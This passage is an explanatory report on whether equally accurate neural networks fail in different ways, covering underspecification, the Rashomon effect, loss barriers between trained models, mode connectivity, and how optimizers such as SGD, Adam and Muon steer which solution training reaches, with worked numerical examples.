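# Do Neural Networks with the Same Score but Different Minima Fail in Different Ways?

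## What does it mean for two models with the same score to fail differently?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights using examples, such as labeled photographs or sentences paired with the word that comes next. Developers then test the network on items that were not in the training data and usually summarize the result as a single score, such as the share of items it got right. Two networks with the same design and training data can reach the same score with very different weights. They may or may not make the same mistakes, because a score of 95% means only that each network got 5% of the items wrong, and those items can differ.

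Few people who use a model can check this themselves, because they see the result of just one complete training run. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) examined model cards, the public descriptions released with models, for language models that developers had adapted from existing ones. Three cards in a random sample of 200 models reported results from more than one run, and none did among the 100 most downloaded models.

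### Loss, weights and minima

Training measures a network's error with the loss, which is the average penalty over the training examples. For weights w, the loss is L(w) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ), where f(xᵢ; w) is the network's output on the i-th of N inputs, yᵢ is the correct answer, and ℓ is the penalty for the gap between them. The loss landscape is a map in which each location is a possible setting of the weights and the altitude is the loss there. This picture is exact for two weights, but real networks have millions or billions, so intuitions about hills and valleys only partly carry over.

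Gradient descent moves downhill on this surface. At each step it computes the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, and changes the weights a little in the opposite direction: w ← w − η∇L(w), where η is a small step size. Computing the gradient over the full data at every step takes too much computation, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random batch of examples, and each step goes only roughly downhill. SGD, Adam and Muon are all optimizers, which are rules for turning gradients into weight changes. The randomness in a run comes from the order of the batches and from the starting weights, which developers usually draw at random. A seed is the number that fixes these random choices, so changing only the seed gives a new run of the same recipe.

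Training moves a network's weights toward a minimum, a setting from which no small change lowers the loss. In practice, training stops near one, and researchers loosely call the stopping point a minimum too.

For some losses, it hardly matters where the descent begins. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph: f(λa + (1 − λ)b) ≤ λf(a) + (1 − λ)f(b) for every λ between 0 and 1. Every local minimum of a convex loss has the same value, which is the lowest the loss can reach. The *Convexity* chapter of the open textbook Dive into Deep Learning proves this by contradiction. Suppose a is a local minimum and some other point b has a lower loss. The line from a to b slopes downward, and the graph lies on or below it, so points right next to a in the direction of b have a lower loss than a, which contradicts a being a local minimum.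 The lowest value may still occur at many points. For example, max(|x| − 1, 0) equals zero everywhere from −1 to 1, and a descent can stop anywhere in that range.

The loss of a neural network is generally not convex, so it can have several minima of different depths. The Dive into Deep Learning chapter *Optimization and Deep Learning* illustrates this with the curve x·cos(πx) between −1 and 2, which has a shallow minimum near x = −0.3 and a much deeper one near x = 1.1. Gradient descent reaches the shallow minimum if it starts at −0.5 and the deeper one if it starts at 0.5. The noise from random batches can sometimes move a run out of a shallow minimum.

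For a long time, people doubted that neural networks would work, partly because training might get stuck in a bad minimum. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) describe how this worry faded. Large networks under standard training kept reaching good solutions, and theoretical and empirical work suggested that at scale all minima perform about as well as the best one. Many researchers then came to treat training much like a convex problem, where only speed is left to improve. Pascanu and colleagues object that two minima can be equally good by the usual measure and still be different kinds of solution. Their position paper mainly raises the problem, and they describe its small experiments as closer to thought experiments.

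### Different weights, same function

Some differences between minima make no difference to anything the network does. Take a network with one input x and two hidden units, the intermediate calculations between input and output:

f(x) = v₁σ(u₁x + b₁) + v₂σ(u₂x + b₂)

Here σ is a fixed nonlinear function, and the u, b and v are weights. If we swap all the weights of the first unit with those of the second, the sum has the same two terms in the opposite order. The network is now at another point in the loss landscape, possibly a distant one, but its predictions are the same on every input.

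The number of such twins grows very quickly with the size of the network. A layer of n units can be ordered in n! ways, or 3,628,800 ways for ten units. *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (Brea, Simsek and colleagues, 2019) shows that in a network with d − 1 hidden layers of n units each, any lowest point has (n!)^(d−1) − 1 equivalent partners, provided that no two units in a layer are identical. With two hidden layers of ten units each, that is about 13 trillion.

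*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues other transformations besides reordering. Many networks use units that pass positive values on and turn negative ones into zero. Doubling such a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones doesn't change the output, and the same is true for any other positive factor. Transformers, the design behind current language models, also have weights that can change without affecting the output. Two of the weight matrices in their attention layers, Q and K, affect the result only through the product QKᵀ. Replacing Q with Qg⁻¹ and K with Kgᵀ, for any invertible matrix g, leaves that product the same.

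A large distance between two models' weights is not by itself evidence that the models behave differently, and there are vastly more minima than distinct solutions. To find out whether two models fail differently, we have to compare their outputs.

### Three levels of difference

Models with the same score can differ only in their weights, as the swapped network does. They can also differ in their individual errors, so that one misses an item the other gets right. Or they can differ in failure type, which is a describable class of inputs on which a model errs much more often than on others. These levels are easy to confuse, and an invented example helps to distinguish them.

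A test has 1,000 sentences, 50 of which contain a negation ("the delivery did not arrive"). Models A and C each make 50 errors, spread evenly across all kinds of sentences, and they never get the same sentence wrong. Model B also makes 50 errors, one on each of the negated sentences.

| Model | Errors on the 50 negation items | Errors on the other 950 items | Score on this test | Score if negation rises to 30% of inputs |
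|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 | 95% | 95% |
| B | 50 | 0 | 95% | 70% |
| C | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 | 95% | 95% |

All three models have the same in-distribution score, which is the average performance on test items drawn from the same source as the training data. The last column shows why their scores can differ on other data. Overall accuracy is an average of the accuracy on each kind of input, weighted by how common that kind is. A and C are right on 95% of both negated and other sentences, so changing the mix doesn't affect their accuracy. B gets every negated sentence wrong and every other sentence right, so its accuracy is 95% when 5% of sentences are negated but 70% when 30% are. A user whose customers write mostly complaints might get 70% accuracy from B, with no way to foresee it from the 95% score.

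B differs from A and C in its failure profile, meaning its error rates by item or by type instead of one average. Counting disagreements would not have revealed this. A and C differ on 100 items, since each misses 50 that the other gets right. A and B share two or three errors, so they differ on only about 95. By that measure A and C are the less similar pair, although either could replace the other for most purposes.

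Real cases are less clear than B. A model that makes random errors at a rate of 5% will miss two or three of the 50 negated sentences on average, but about 4% of such models will miss six or more. An analyst who searches through twenty or thirty categories should therefore expect to find one that looks bad by chance. The analyst can also invent a description after the fact to fit almost any set of errors. A description identifies a real failure type only if it also predicts errors on new items.

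### Underspecification

Nothing in the ordinary test favours A over B. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, a paper that first circulated in 2020, gave this situation its current name. They consider a whole pipeline: the data, the class F of functions that the network can represent, the training procedure, and the checks on the result. Let P be the distribution that supplies the training data, and let the risk R(f) be the expected loss of a predictor f on new examples from P. Some predictors come so close to the lowest achievable risk that the pipeline's own checks cannot tell them apart. Call this near-optimal set F∗. With an explicit tolerance ε,

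F∗ = { f in F : R(f) ≤ lowest risk in F + ε }.

A pipeline is underspecified when it can return many different members of F∗. This causes harm when those members behave differently on inputs that are rare under P or absent from it. Good held-out performance is evidence only of good average performance on more data of the same kind. In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, D'Amour and Heller (2021) describe underspecification as a gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and those the pipeline enforces.

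The same condition occurs in models other than neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate it with a standard epidemic model that has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D a person stays infectious. While almost everybody is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D per day. If the early data show growth of 0.2 per day, then β = 0.3 with D = 10 fits, and so does β = 0.45 with D = 4. The forecasts differ later. In the first case each infected person initially infects three others, and about 30% of the population is ill at once at the peak. In the second case each initially infects 1.8 others, and the peak is about 12%. The early data are consistent with both forecasts, and which one a fitting procedure returns can depend on its initial guess.

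Finding such differences in trained networks requires a stress test, a test set built to probe one required behaviour, often with rare or altered inputs. For model B, the set could contain only negated sentences. D'Amour (2021) describes the procedure in *Revisiting Rashomon*. Researchers train several copies of a model that usually differ only in their random starting weights, confirm that they score nearly the same on the ordinary test, and then compare them on the stress test.

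D'Amour and colleagues distinguish stress-test failures caused by underspecification from structural failures, such as a skin-cancer classifier's reliance on surgical ink. Doctors often mark skin lesions that they already find suspicious, so in a collection of clinical photographs the ink helps to predict cancer. A classifier that uses the ink will score better on such photographs than one that ignores it, so every well-trained model will tend to use the ink and to fail when it is missing or misleading. Retraining with another seed does not help, because the training objective rewards using the ink.

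*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) gives an example for comparison. In many photograph collections, birds appear in natural settings and cars in cities, so a model can get the label right from either the object's shape or the background. If the two clues work equally well on the training data, a model that relies on shape and a model that relies on background will have the same score, and they will differ only on pictures such as a bird in a street. Here the training objective permits both the good solution and the bad one, and some arbitrary feature of the run may determine which one the model learns.

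Retraining with several seeds is a rough way to tell these situations apart. If some runs pass the stress test and others fail, the pipeline does not determine the behaviour, and the failure is due to underspecification. If every run fails, the result is less conclusive, because the cause may be structural, or the seeds may reach only a small part of F∗ and a different optimizer or starting point would have found a better model.

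### The Rashomon effect

Statisticians knew about this problem well before deep learning. Breiman (2001) named it the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses to a death agree on the facts but tell very different stories. His simplest example is choosing the best five of 30 predictors for a regression. Of the roughly 140,000 possible choices, many usually come within 1% of the lowest error, but they lead to different conclusions about which variables matter. Breiman saw the same effect when he trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, with new random starting weights each time. He found 32 distinct minima with about equal test error.

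D'Amour argues that as models became more accurate over the last decades, they left more room for rival accounts, because the gains came from increasingly flexible models, which can solve a task in more ways. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) still treats it as established that many distinct networks perform equally well with different internal mechanisms.

However, two models can work differently and still make the same mistakes. If two variables in a regression nearly always move together, one equation may use the first and another the second, and their predictions will hardly differ. Breiman compared the form of his models and their average error, but did not list which items each network got wrong. His result therefore shows that different solutions can have equal scores, but not whether they fail in different ways.

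Related terms also differ in meaning. Teney and colleagues note that the Rashomon effect concerns models with similar error on ordinary data, however they behave on other data. Predictive multiplicity is the narrower case in which such models give conflicting predictions on ordinary data, as A and C do in the negation example. Teney and colleagues reserve underspecification for models that do equally well on ordinary data but behave differently on unfamiliar data.

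### Two claims to keep apart

The title question of this report combines the claim that models with equal scores fail in different ways with the claim that they do so because they sit at different minima. Evidence for the first claim does not establish the second. Models with equal scores can fail differently for some other reason, and they can also sit at different minima yet fail in the same way.

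The swapped hidden units give different minima that fail in the same way. Models can also fail differently while belonging to one connected set of minima, as a two-weight version of the bird example shows. Let s be +1 for a bird's shape and −1 for a car's, let b be +1 for a natural background and −1 for a street, and let the model output ps + qb, where the correct answer is +1 for birds and −1 for cars. In the training data s and b always agree, so the squared loss is (p + q − 1)², which is convex and equals zero along the entire line p + q = 1. The model with p = 1 and q = 0 correctly classifies a bird in a street, while the model with p = 0 and q = 1 classifies it as a car. Both score perfectly on ordinary data, and moving from one to the other along the line never raises the loss.

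In the epidemic model, too, every pair of β and D with β − 1/D = 0.2 fits the early data equally well, and these pairs form one continuous curve. Underspecification requires the training data to leave some freedom in the model, and a loss landscape with many separate valleys is only one possible source of that freedom.

To support the claim about failure types, an experiment must compare errors by kind over several runs and show that the differences are larger than chance would produce. The claim about minima needs more evidence. It would gain support if models from the same low-loss region shared failures, equally accurate models from separate regions did not, and this pattern held when the optimizer and training data were held fixed.

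## Why do repeated training runs end at different minima?

Training usually stops short of an exact minimum, so when researchers write that two runs ended at "different minima", they mean different solutions or different basins. A basin is a region of low loss where the loss hardly rises along the straight line between any two points.

### What varies between runs

Training runs differ in their starting weights and batch order, and often in other random choices too. Many recipes randomly crop or mirror the training images (augmentation), and some switch off a random selection of hidden units at each step (dropout). Setting the random seed can fix all of these choices.

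Rounding is harder to control. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of addition. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. Graphics processors compute parts of a sum in parallel and can combine them in a different order from run to run. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured this effect in cuDNN, a widely used library of basic neural-network operations, and found that it changed the output of a single operation by 0.003% in one test. Setting a seed doesn't control this effect. Developers can switch it off, but this slows computation.

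Summers and Dinneen varied one source of randomness at a time and held the others fixed. For each source, they trained 100 copies of a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The models classified about 90% of the test images correctly.

| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Test images on which two models disagreed |
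|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Rounding in cuDNN | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these | 0.26 | 10.7% |

Training from completely new starting weights made the models differ from each other no more than rounding errors did, and combining all the sources of randomness added almost no further difference. This suggests that the size of the initial disturbance hardly matters, because training amplifies even a very small one.

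### How a tiny difference grows

A loss with a single weight shows how a small difference can send two runs to different minima. The loss L(w) = (w² − 1)² has minima at w = 1 and w = −1 and a peak between them at w = 0. Near the peak the slope is about −4w, so with a step size of 0.05 each step of gradient descent multiplies w by about 1.2. A run that starts at 0.001 moves right, and one that starts at −0.001 moves left. After 30 steps each is more than 200 times as far from the peak as when it started, and they go on to reach opposite minima. Near a minimum, the same step size multiplies a small deviation by about 0.6, so the deviation soon disappears. A small difference therefore matters most while a run can still reach either minimum.

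Summers and Dinneen looked for the smallest change that would have this effect in a real network. They changed one weight in the first layer to the next number the computer can represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313, and kept everything else the same. After one pass through the training data, the two networks had accuracies of 25.74% and 25.56%. The gap was 2.3 percentage points after two passes and 10.4 points after three (41.27% against 30.85%). By the end, both networks reached about 90%.

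In 100 training runs that each changed one bit of a different starting weight, pairs of the resulting models disagreed on 10.6% of the test images, as many as with entirely new starting weights. The result was much the same for a small language model and for a larger classifier trained on ImageNet, a dataset of over a million photographs. The effect was weaker on MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits, where changing one bit produced about half as much disagreement as all the sources of randomness together.

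In the experiments, the one-bit change did not alter any of a linear model's test predictions. The loss of a linear model is convex, so gradient descent with small enough steps never moves two copies of the model further apart. Adding one hidden layer made the final accuracy vary again.

### The barrier between two models

To find out whether two runs have ended in different basins, researchers blend the two sets of weights and measure the loss of the blends. For models with weights w_A and w_B, the barrier is

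B = max over λ from 0 to 1 of [ L((1 − λ)w_A + λw_B) − ((1 − λ)L(w_A) + λL(w_B)) ].

The first term is the loss of a network whose weights are a mixture of A's and B's. The second is the loss we would expect if it changed evenly from A's value to B's. Here is a calculation with made-up losses:

| λ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the blended network | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
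| Expected from A and B | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Excess | 0 | 0.49 | 1.38 | 0.77 | 0 |

The barrier is the largest excess, 1.38. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) uses this version of the formula, while *BUMP* (2026) subtracts the plain average of the two models' losses. The two versions give the same result when both models have the same loss.

The barrier is always zero on a convex surface, so two models with a positive barrier between them cannot lie in one convex region. Researchers usually take a barrier near zero as a sign that the models share a basin, although checking one line cannot show this for the whole region.

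Two networks can make identical predictions even when there is a high barrier between them. For example, the network f(x) = v₁σ(u₁x) + v₂σ(u₂x), where σ keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero, computes the absolute value of x when u₁ = 1, u₂ = −1 and v₁ = v₂ = 1. Swapping the two hidden units gives u₁ = −1 and u₂ = 1 without changing the function. Halfway between these two settings, u₁ and u₂ are both zero, so the output is zero for every input. If the test inputs are −1 and 1 and the correct answer is 1 for both, the squared loss is 0 at each end and 1 in the middle, so the barrier is 1.

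### When runs separate

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) used barriers to find out when runs separate during training. They trained a 20-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 up to a chosen step, copied it, and slightly changed the weights of one copy. They then trained both copies to the end with the same data order and augmentation, using deterministic computation. Without the change, the two copies finished identical, so any difference at the end came from that change.

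Kwok and colleagues disturbed the weights in two ways. They either pushed them in the direction of the gradient from an extra random batch, as an additional training step would, or added random noise with the same distribution as the starting weights. They scaled both disturbances relative to the size of the starting weights, down to 0.01%, and in the most extreme test they changed only one weight by an amount this small.

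They measured how far the finished copies had diverged in four ways:

- the distance between their weights;
- the barrier between them;
- the barrier after reordering the hidden units of one copy to match the other as closely as possible;
- the difference between their last hidden layers, judged by which test images each layer represents as similar.

At the very start of training, changing even one weight reliably produced a barrier, and both kinds of disturbance had this effect. The same disturbances caused much smaller barriers just 0.5% of the way through training, about 125 steps into a run of 25,000. After the halfway point, only disturbances as large as 10% of the starting weights still produced a barrier. A wider, shallower network and a slower initial increase in step size both made training more stable, but even together they did not remove the barriers from disturbances at the start.

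Reordering the hidden units did not lower the barriers. Copies with higher barriers also had less similar hidden layers. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the copies had probably learned different functions, not just reordered versions of the same network. They acknowledge that a better matching method might still find a path with a low barrier. Their measures also do not identify the kinds of images on which the copies differ.

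The one-weight example above predicts that a gap grows exponentially while a run is near a peak. Kwok and colleagues looked for exponential growth over all of training and did not find it in either the distance between weights or the barrier. The example can therefore explain how runs begin to separate, but not how the separation develops later.

Summers and Dinneen had reached a different conclusion about timing. They trained models identically at first, then let the randomness differ. Even when they waited for 50 of the 500 passes through the data, the final accuracies varied nearly as much as when the runs differed from the start. The two studies are probably compatible, because Summers and Dinneen let the randomness differ for the rest of training and measured the spread of accuracy, not barriers. Models in the same basin can still get different items wrong. Kwok and colleagues give this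 as a likely reason their copies had somewhat different hidden layers even when the barrier was zero.

### Runs that start from one pretrained model

Developers often fine-tune a model, training it further on a specific task after it has been trained on a large dataset. Researchers expected fine-tuning runs from the same pretrained model to end in one basin because the runs start with identical weights and are already past the early, sensitive phase of training. Kwok and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Neyshabur and colleagues that found a shared basin in image models.

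The results of their own experiments with image classifiers are mostly consistent with this. They pretrained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. When they started from the fully pretrained network, disturbances of up to 1% left a barrier between the two copies that rounded to 0.00. The copies' weights still ended about 38 to 40 units apart, so they were distant but in the same basin. The same network trained from random starting weights had large barriers.

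This expectation has held up less well for language models. In 2023, Juneja and colleagues found that ordinary training randomness can send fine-tuning runs of the same pretrained language model into different basins. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, from versions saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two of the tasks, judging whether a sentence answers a question and whether one sentence follows from another, the barriers were largest for the version with the most pretraining. They saw the same tendency when they fine-tuned OLMo, a newer open model with about a billion weights, on mathematical word problems. They suspect that long pretraining can make a model more brittle, but they did not test this.

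### Matching hidden units

The absolute-value example suggests that we can remove some barriers by reordering one network's units to match the other's before blending the networks. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) traces this idea to a 2021 conjecture by Entezari and colleagues that SGD solutions lie in a single basin once their hidden units are correctly matched.

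Ainsworth and colleagues developed practical matching methods in 2022. One of them, weight matching, pairs the units of two networks so that their incoming and outgoing weights are as similar as possible. Reordering one layer also reorders the inputs to the next, so the method works through the layers repeatedly until the pairing stops improving. They used this kind of matching to reduce the barrier between independently trained image classifiers to zero.

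This success depends on the network. It came from wide networks, and *Do We Really Need Permutations?* reports that widening networks can be enough without any reordering. Weight matching did not help with the copies that Kwok and colleagues had separated, even though the copies had started with their units in the same order. The conjecture remains unproved, and a failed match is hard to interpret because there are far too many possible orderings to check them all.

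### Curved paths

A barrier on the straight line also leaves open whether there is a way around it. In the absolute-value example there is one if the network has a spare third unit with v₃ = 0:

1. Set u₃ to 1. The output does not change, because v₃ is zero.
2. Lower v₁ to 0 while raising v₃ to 1. The two units do the same job, so the output stays the same.
3. Change u₁ from 1 to −1, which has no effect while v₁ is zero.
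4. Transfer the second unit's output weight to the first in the same way, change u₂ to 1, and transfer the third unit's output weight to the second.

The first two units have now swapped positions, and the loss stayed at zero throughout. Larger networks usually have spare capacity, which helps explain why their solutions are often connected.

In 2018, Garipov et al. and Draxler et al. found such curved paths between real networks trained with different seeds. Draxler's method starts with a row of points on the straight line between two solutions, then moves them downhill while imaginary springs hold the row together. It adds new points wherever the loss is still high. Some of the early evidence was weaker than it looked because, according to *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025), the two ImageNet models that Garipov et al. connected were both fine-tuned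 from the same pretrained model.

Training runs rarely drift from one minimum to another, even when a path of low loss connects them. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) explain why in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*. They constructed paths between CIFAR-10 classifiers and found that the loss stayed low along each path, but the valley around it became narrower away from the two ends. The random batches of SGD constantly push a model a little way up the valley walls. Where the valley is narrower, the walls are steeper, so the same push raises the loss more, and on average the model moves back toward the wider section.

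Di Carlo and colleagues' simplest model of this effect is the loss V(x, y) = ½g(y)x², where the valley floor runs along y at zero loss and g(y) is the steepness of the walls. Noise of strength T produces an average push along the floor proportional to −T·g′(y)/g(y), which points toward less steep walls and vanishes without noise. They tested this by placing networks partway along a path between two solutions and continuing SGD while holding them on the path. The networks returned to the ends, and returned faster with smaller batches or larger steps, both of which increase the noise. Two solutions can therefore lie in the same connected low-loss region and still be separate outcomes of training.

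### Barriers in language models

Researchers have only recently measured barriers between large language models. Transformers allow more changes that leave the output unaffected than simple networks do, including the changes to the attention matrices described earlier, so reordering units is often not enough. Theus and colleagues therefore used learned matching, which trains these changes to minimize the blended networks' loss. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) extended this method by transforming both models instead of one. In the table, the GPT-2 figures come from Theus and colleagues and the others from Li and Shen.

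| Pair of models | Barrier without matching | After weight matching | After learned matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT-2 | 4.35 | 1.57 | 0.41 |
| Pythia, 160 million weights | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 1 billion weights | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |
| OLMo, 7 billion weights | 8.10 | not reported | 1.53 |

These losses are logarithms of probabilities, so a barrier of 4.60 means that the blended model typically gives the correct next token (a word or part of a word) about a hundredth of the probability the original models do. With a barrier of 0.23, the probability is only about a fifth lower.

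The remaining barriers fall further if the path can bend. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2 models on five text collections and connected pairs trained with the same optimizer. After learned matching, the straight-line barriers were between 0.18 and 0.45. Replacing the line with two straight segments that meet at a trained midpoint lowered the barriers to between 0.01 and 0.06.

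These numbers do not show that the original models are nearly the same. Li and Shen trained the matching on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured the barrier on other text from that collection. Some of the blended models predicted this text better than either original did, so the procedure had evidently adapted them to it. On other tasks, the blends did much worse than the originals. The billion-weight Pythia model answered 83.9% of a set of science questions correctly, while the matched blend answered 64.4%. The two Pythia models in each pair also trained on different versions of the data, one with duplicates removed, so their barriers do not isolate the effect of random choices.

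### How long the starting weights matter

We cannot infer from early sensitivity how much of the starting point survives to the end of training. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) studied one part of this question in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* They multiplied the random starting weights of CIFAR-10 classifiers by factors from 0.1 to 2.5 and compared the accuracy of the trained models.

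With SGD, a small step size and batches of 128 images, average test accuracy fell from 85.0% with the smallest starting weights to 58.6% with the largest, although all of these models got at least 99.5% of the training images right. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 made almost no difference. Other optimizers reduced the gap to 4 or 5 points under the same conditions. A standard, well-tuned SGD recipe removed the gap and reached 94.2% test accuracy.

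A model with two weights, f(x) = abx, shows how the starting weights can affect which minimum a run reaches. Suppose the loss is (abx − y)², and let g = 2x(abx − y). Under gradient descent with very small steps, a changes at the rate −gb and b at the rate −ga, so a² − b² changes at the rate −2gab + 2gab = 0 and keeps its starting value. If x = y = 1 and both weights are positive, a run that starts with a² − b² = 0 ends at a = b = 1, and a run that starts with a² − b² = 3.75 ends at a = 2 and b = 0.5. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, makes a² − b² decay exponentially toward zero.

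Das and colleagues found that in their networks, too, the total shrinking from weight decay mattered more than the length of training. They measured this total as the weight decay strength times the sum of all step sizes. In one comparison, the accuracy gap was 17.4 points at a total of 0.94 and less than one point at 4.7.

These experiments varied the scale of the starting weights, not the random draw. Summers and Dinneen also used SGD with weight decay and data augmentation on CIFAR-10, and pairs of their models disagreed on more than a tenth of the test images. So a training recipe can keep the starting scale from affecting the score while chance still affects which images the model gets wrong.

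## Does the optimizer change what a model gets wrong?

A new optimizer changes every step of a training run systematically, rather than by chance as a new seed does, so it could lead to a different kind of solution with different kinds of mistakes. This is hard to test because optimizers also differ in how well they train a model, and a more accurate model will usually make fewer mistakes of every kind.

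### How SGD, Adam and Muon take a step

SGD updates each weight w by subtracting its gradient g on the current batch, multiplied by the step size η: w ← w − ηg.

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
w ← w − η·m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The constants β₁ and β₂, usually 0.9 and 0.999, set how quickly old gradients fade from the averages. The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and the tiny number ε prevents division by zero. On the first step, m̂ equals g and √v̂ equals the size of g, so Adam moves every weight by η and only the sign of the gradient matters. Theorists often study this sign rule instead of full Adam.

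Suppose two weights have gradients of 4 and 0.04, and the step size is 0.01. SGD moves the weights by 0.04 and 0.0004, while Adam's first step moves both by 0.01.

Muon, which Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, works on a whole matrix of weights at once. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, give the rule for a weight matrix W with gradient G:

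B ← μB + G
B = USVᵀ
W ← W − ηUVᵀ

B accumulates past gradients, and μ sets how quickly they fade. The second line is the singular value decomposition, which separates the directions in which a matrix acts from its strength in each direction (S). Muon drops S, so its step is equally strong in all directions. In practice, Muon approximates UVᵀ with a few matrix multiplications. Adam usually trains the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back.

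The matrix G = [2.1, 1.9; 1.9, 2.1] shows the difference between Adam and Muon. It multiplies the direction (1, 1) by 4 and the direction (1, −1) by 0.2. With a step size of 0.1, the first steps are:

| Optimizer | Matrix subtracted from W | Strength along (1, 1) | Strength along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | [0.21, 0.19; 0.19, 0.21] | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Adam | [0.1, 0.1; 0.1, 0.1] | 0.2 | 0 |
| Muon | [0.1, 0; 0, 0.1] | 0.1 | 0.1 |

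Adam changes all four weights equally but makes no progress along the weaker direction. Its step also depends on the coordinates. If we write the same gradient in coordinates along (1, 1) and (1, −1), it becomes a diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 0.2, and Adam moves equally along both directions.

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) tested this with pairs of networks that start with the same function in different coordinates. Adam separates the two networks at the first step, while SGD and Muon do not. One pair trained on text with Adam still ended with similar validation losses, 1.579 and 1.585. But the first step does not determine how far apart two networks end up. In a larger network trained to convergence, the Muon pairs also ended up apart, by about as much as copies that differed only by a little noise.

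### Which solution a rule reaches

An optimizer's implicit bias is its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that have the same training loss. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (2026) uses the term for whatever determines which of infinitely many global minima training reaches.

We can extend the earlier example of birds and cars to show how this affects mistakes. Suppose the model receives three shape cues, s₁, s₂ and s₃, and one background cue, b, that is twice as strong. Each shape cue is +1 for a bird and −1 for a car, and b is +1 for a natural background and −1 for a street. The model's output is p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + 2qb, and a positive output means "bird". In the training pictures all the cues agree, so the loss is (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + 2q − 1)². The four weights, p₁, p₂, p₃ and q, start at zero.

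The gradient for q is always twice the gradient for each p, so q grows twice as fast under gradient descent, and training ends with each p at 1/7 and q at 2/7. Adam divides out the constant factor of two, so all four weights grow together and end at 1/5. Both models have zero training loss. For a bird in a street, the model trained with gradient descent outputs 3/7 − 4/7 = −1/7 and classifies it as a car, while the model trained with Adam outputs 3/5 − 2/5 = 1/5 and classifies it as a bird.

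As in the two-weight version, both models lie in the same connected set of minima. The outcome reverses if shape is the single strong cue and the background consists of three weak cues, so Adam is not safer in general.

Gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that fit the data, and Adam finds the one with the smallest maximum weight. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites proofs of a similar difference for linear classifiers. Neural networks are harder to analyze, and *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* notes that even using small batches instead of the full dataset can change which solution the optimizer favors.

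### The dispute over flat minima

Researchers first debated the optimizer's effect mainly in terms of average scores. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that flat minima, where the loss rises slowly in all directions, should generalize better than sharp ones. In 2017 Keskar and colleagues linked small batches to flatter minima, so the noise of small batches could explain why SGD did well on new data. Wilson and colleagues argued the same year that adaptive methods such as Adam generalize worse than SGD, a view that became common for image models.

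Dinh and colleagues objected, also in 2017, that sharpness depends on how we write the network. For example, if f(x) = abx and the loss is (ab − 1)², the largest curvature at any minimum is 2(a² + b²). It is 4 at a = b = 1 and about 200 at a = 10 and b = 0.1, although both settings give f(x) = x. Flatness may also be a poor guide to behavior on unfamiliar inputs. Vasudeva and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which flatter minima sometimes performed worse on shifted data.

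### Straight and bent boundaries

Vasudeva and colleagues built a task in which gradient descent and Adam learn visibly different rules. Each input has two informative coordinates. One class forms a single cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one high and one low. The best boundary bends around the left cluster, but a straight vertical line also separates most of the points.

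The network has one hidden layer. Half of its hidden units push the output toward the right-hand class and half toward the left-hand class. The output weights are fixed, and training changes only the direction in which each unit points. A unit is active on inputs that lie roughly in its direction.

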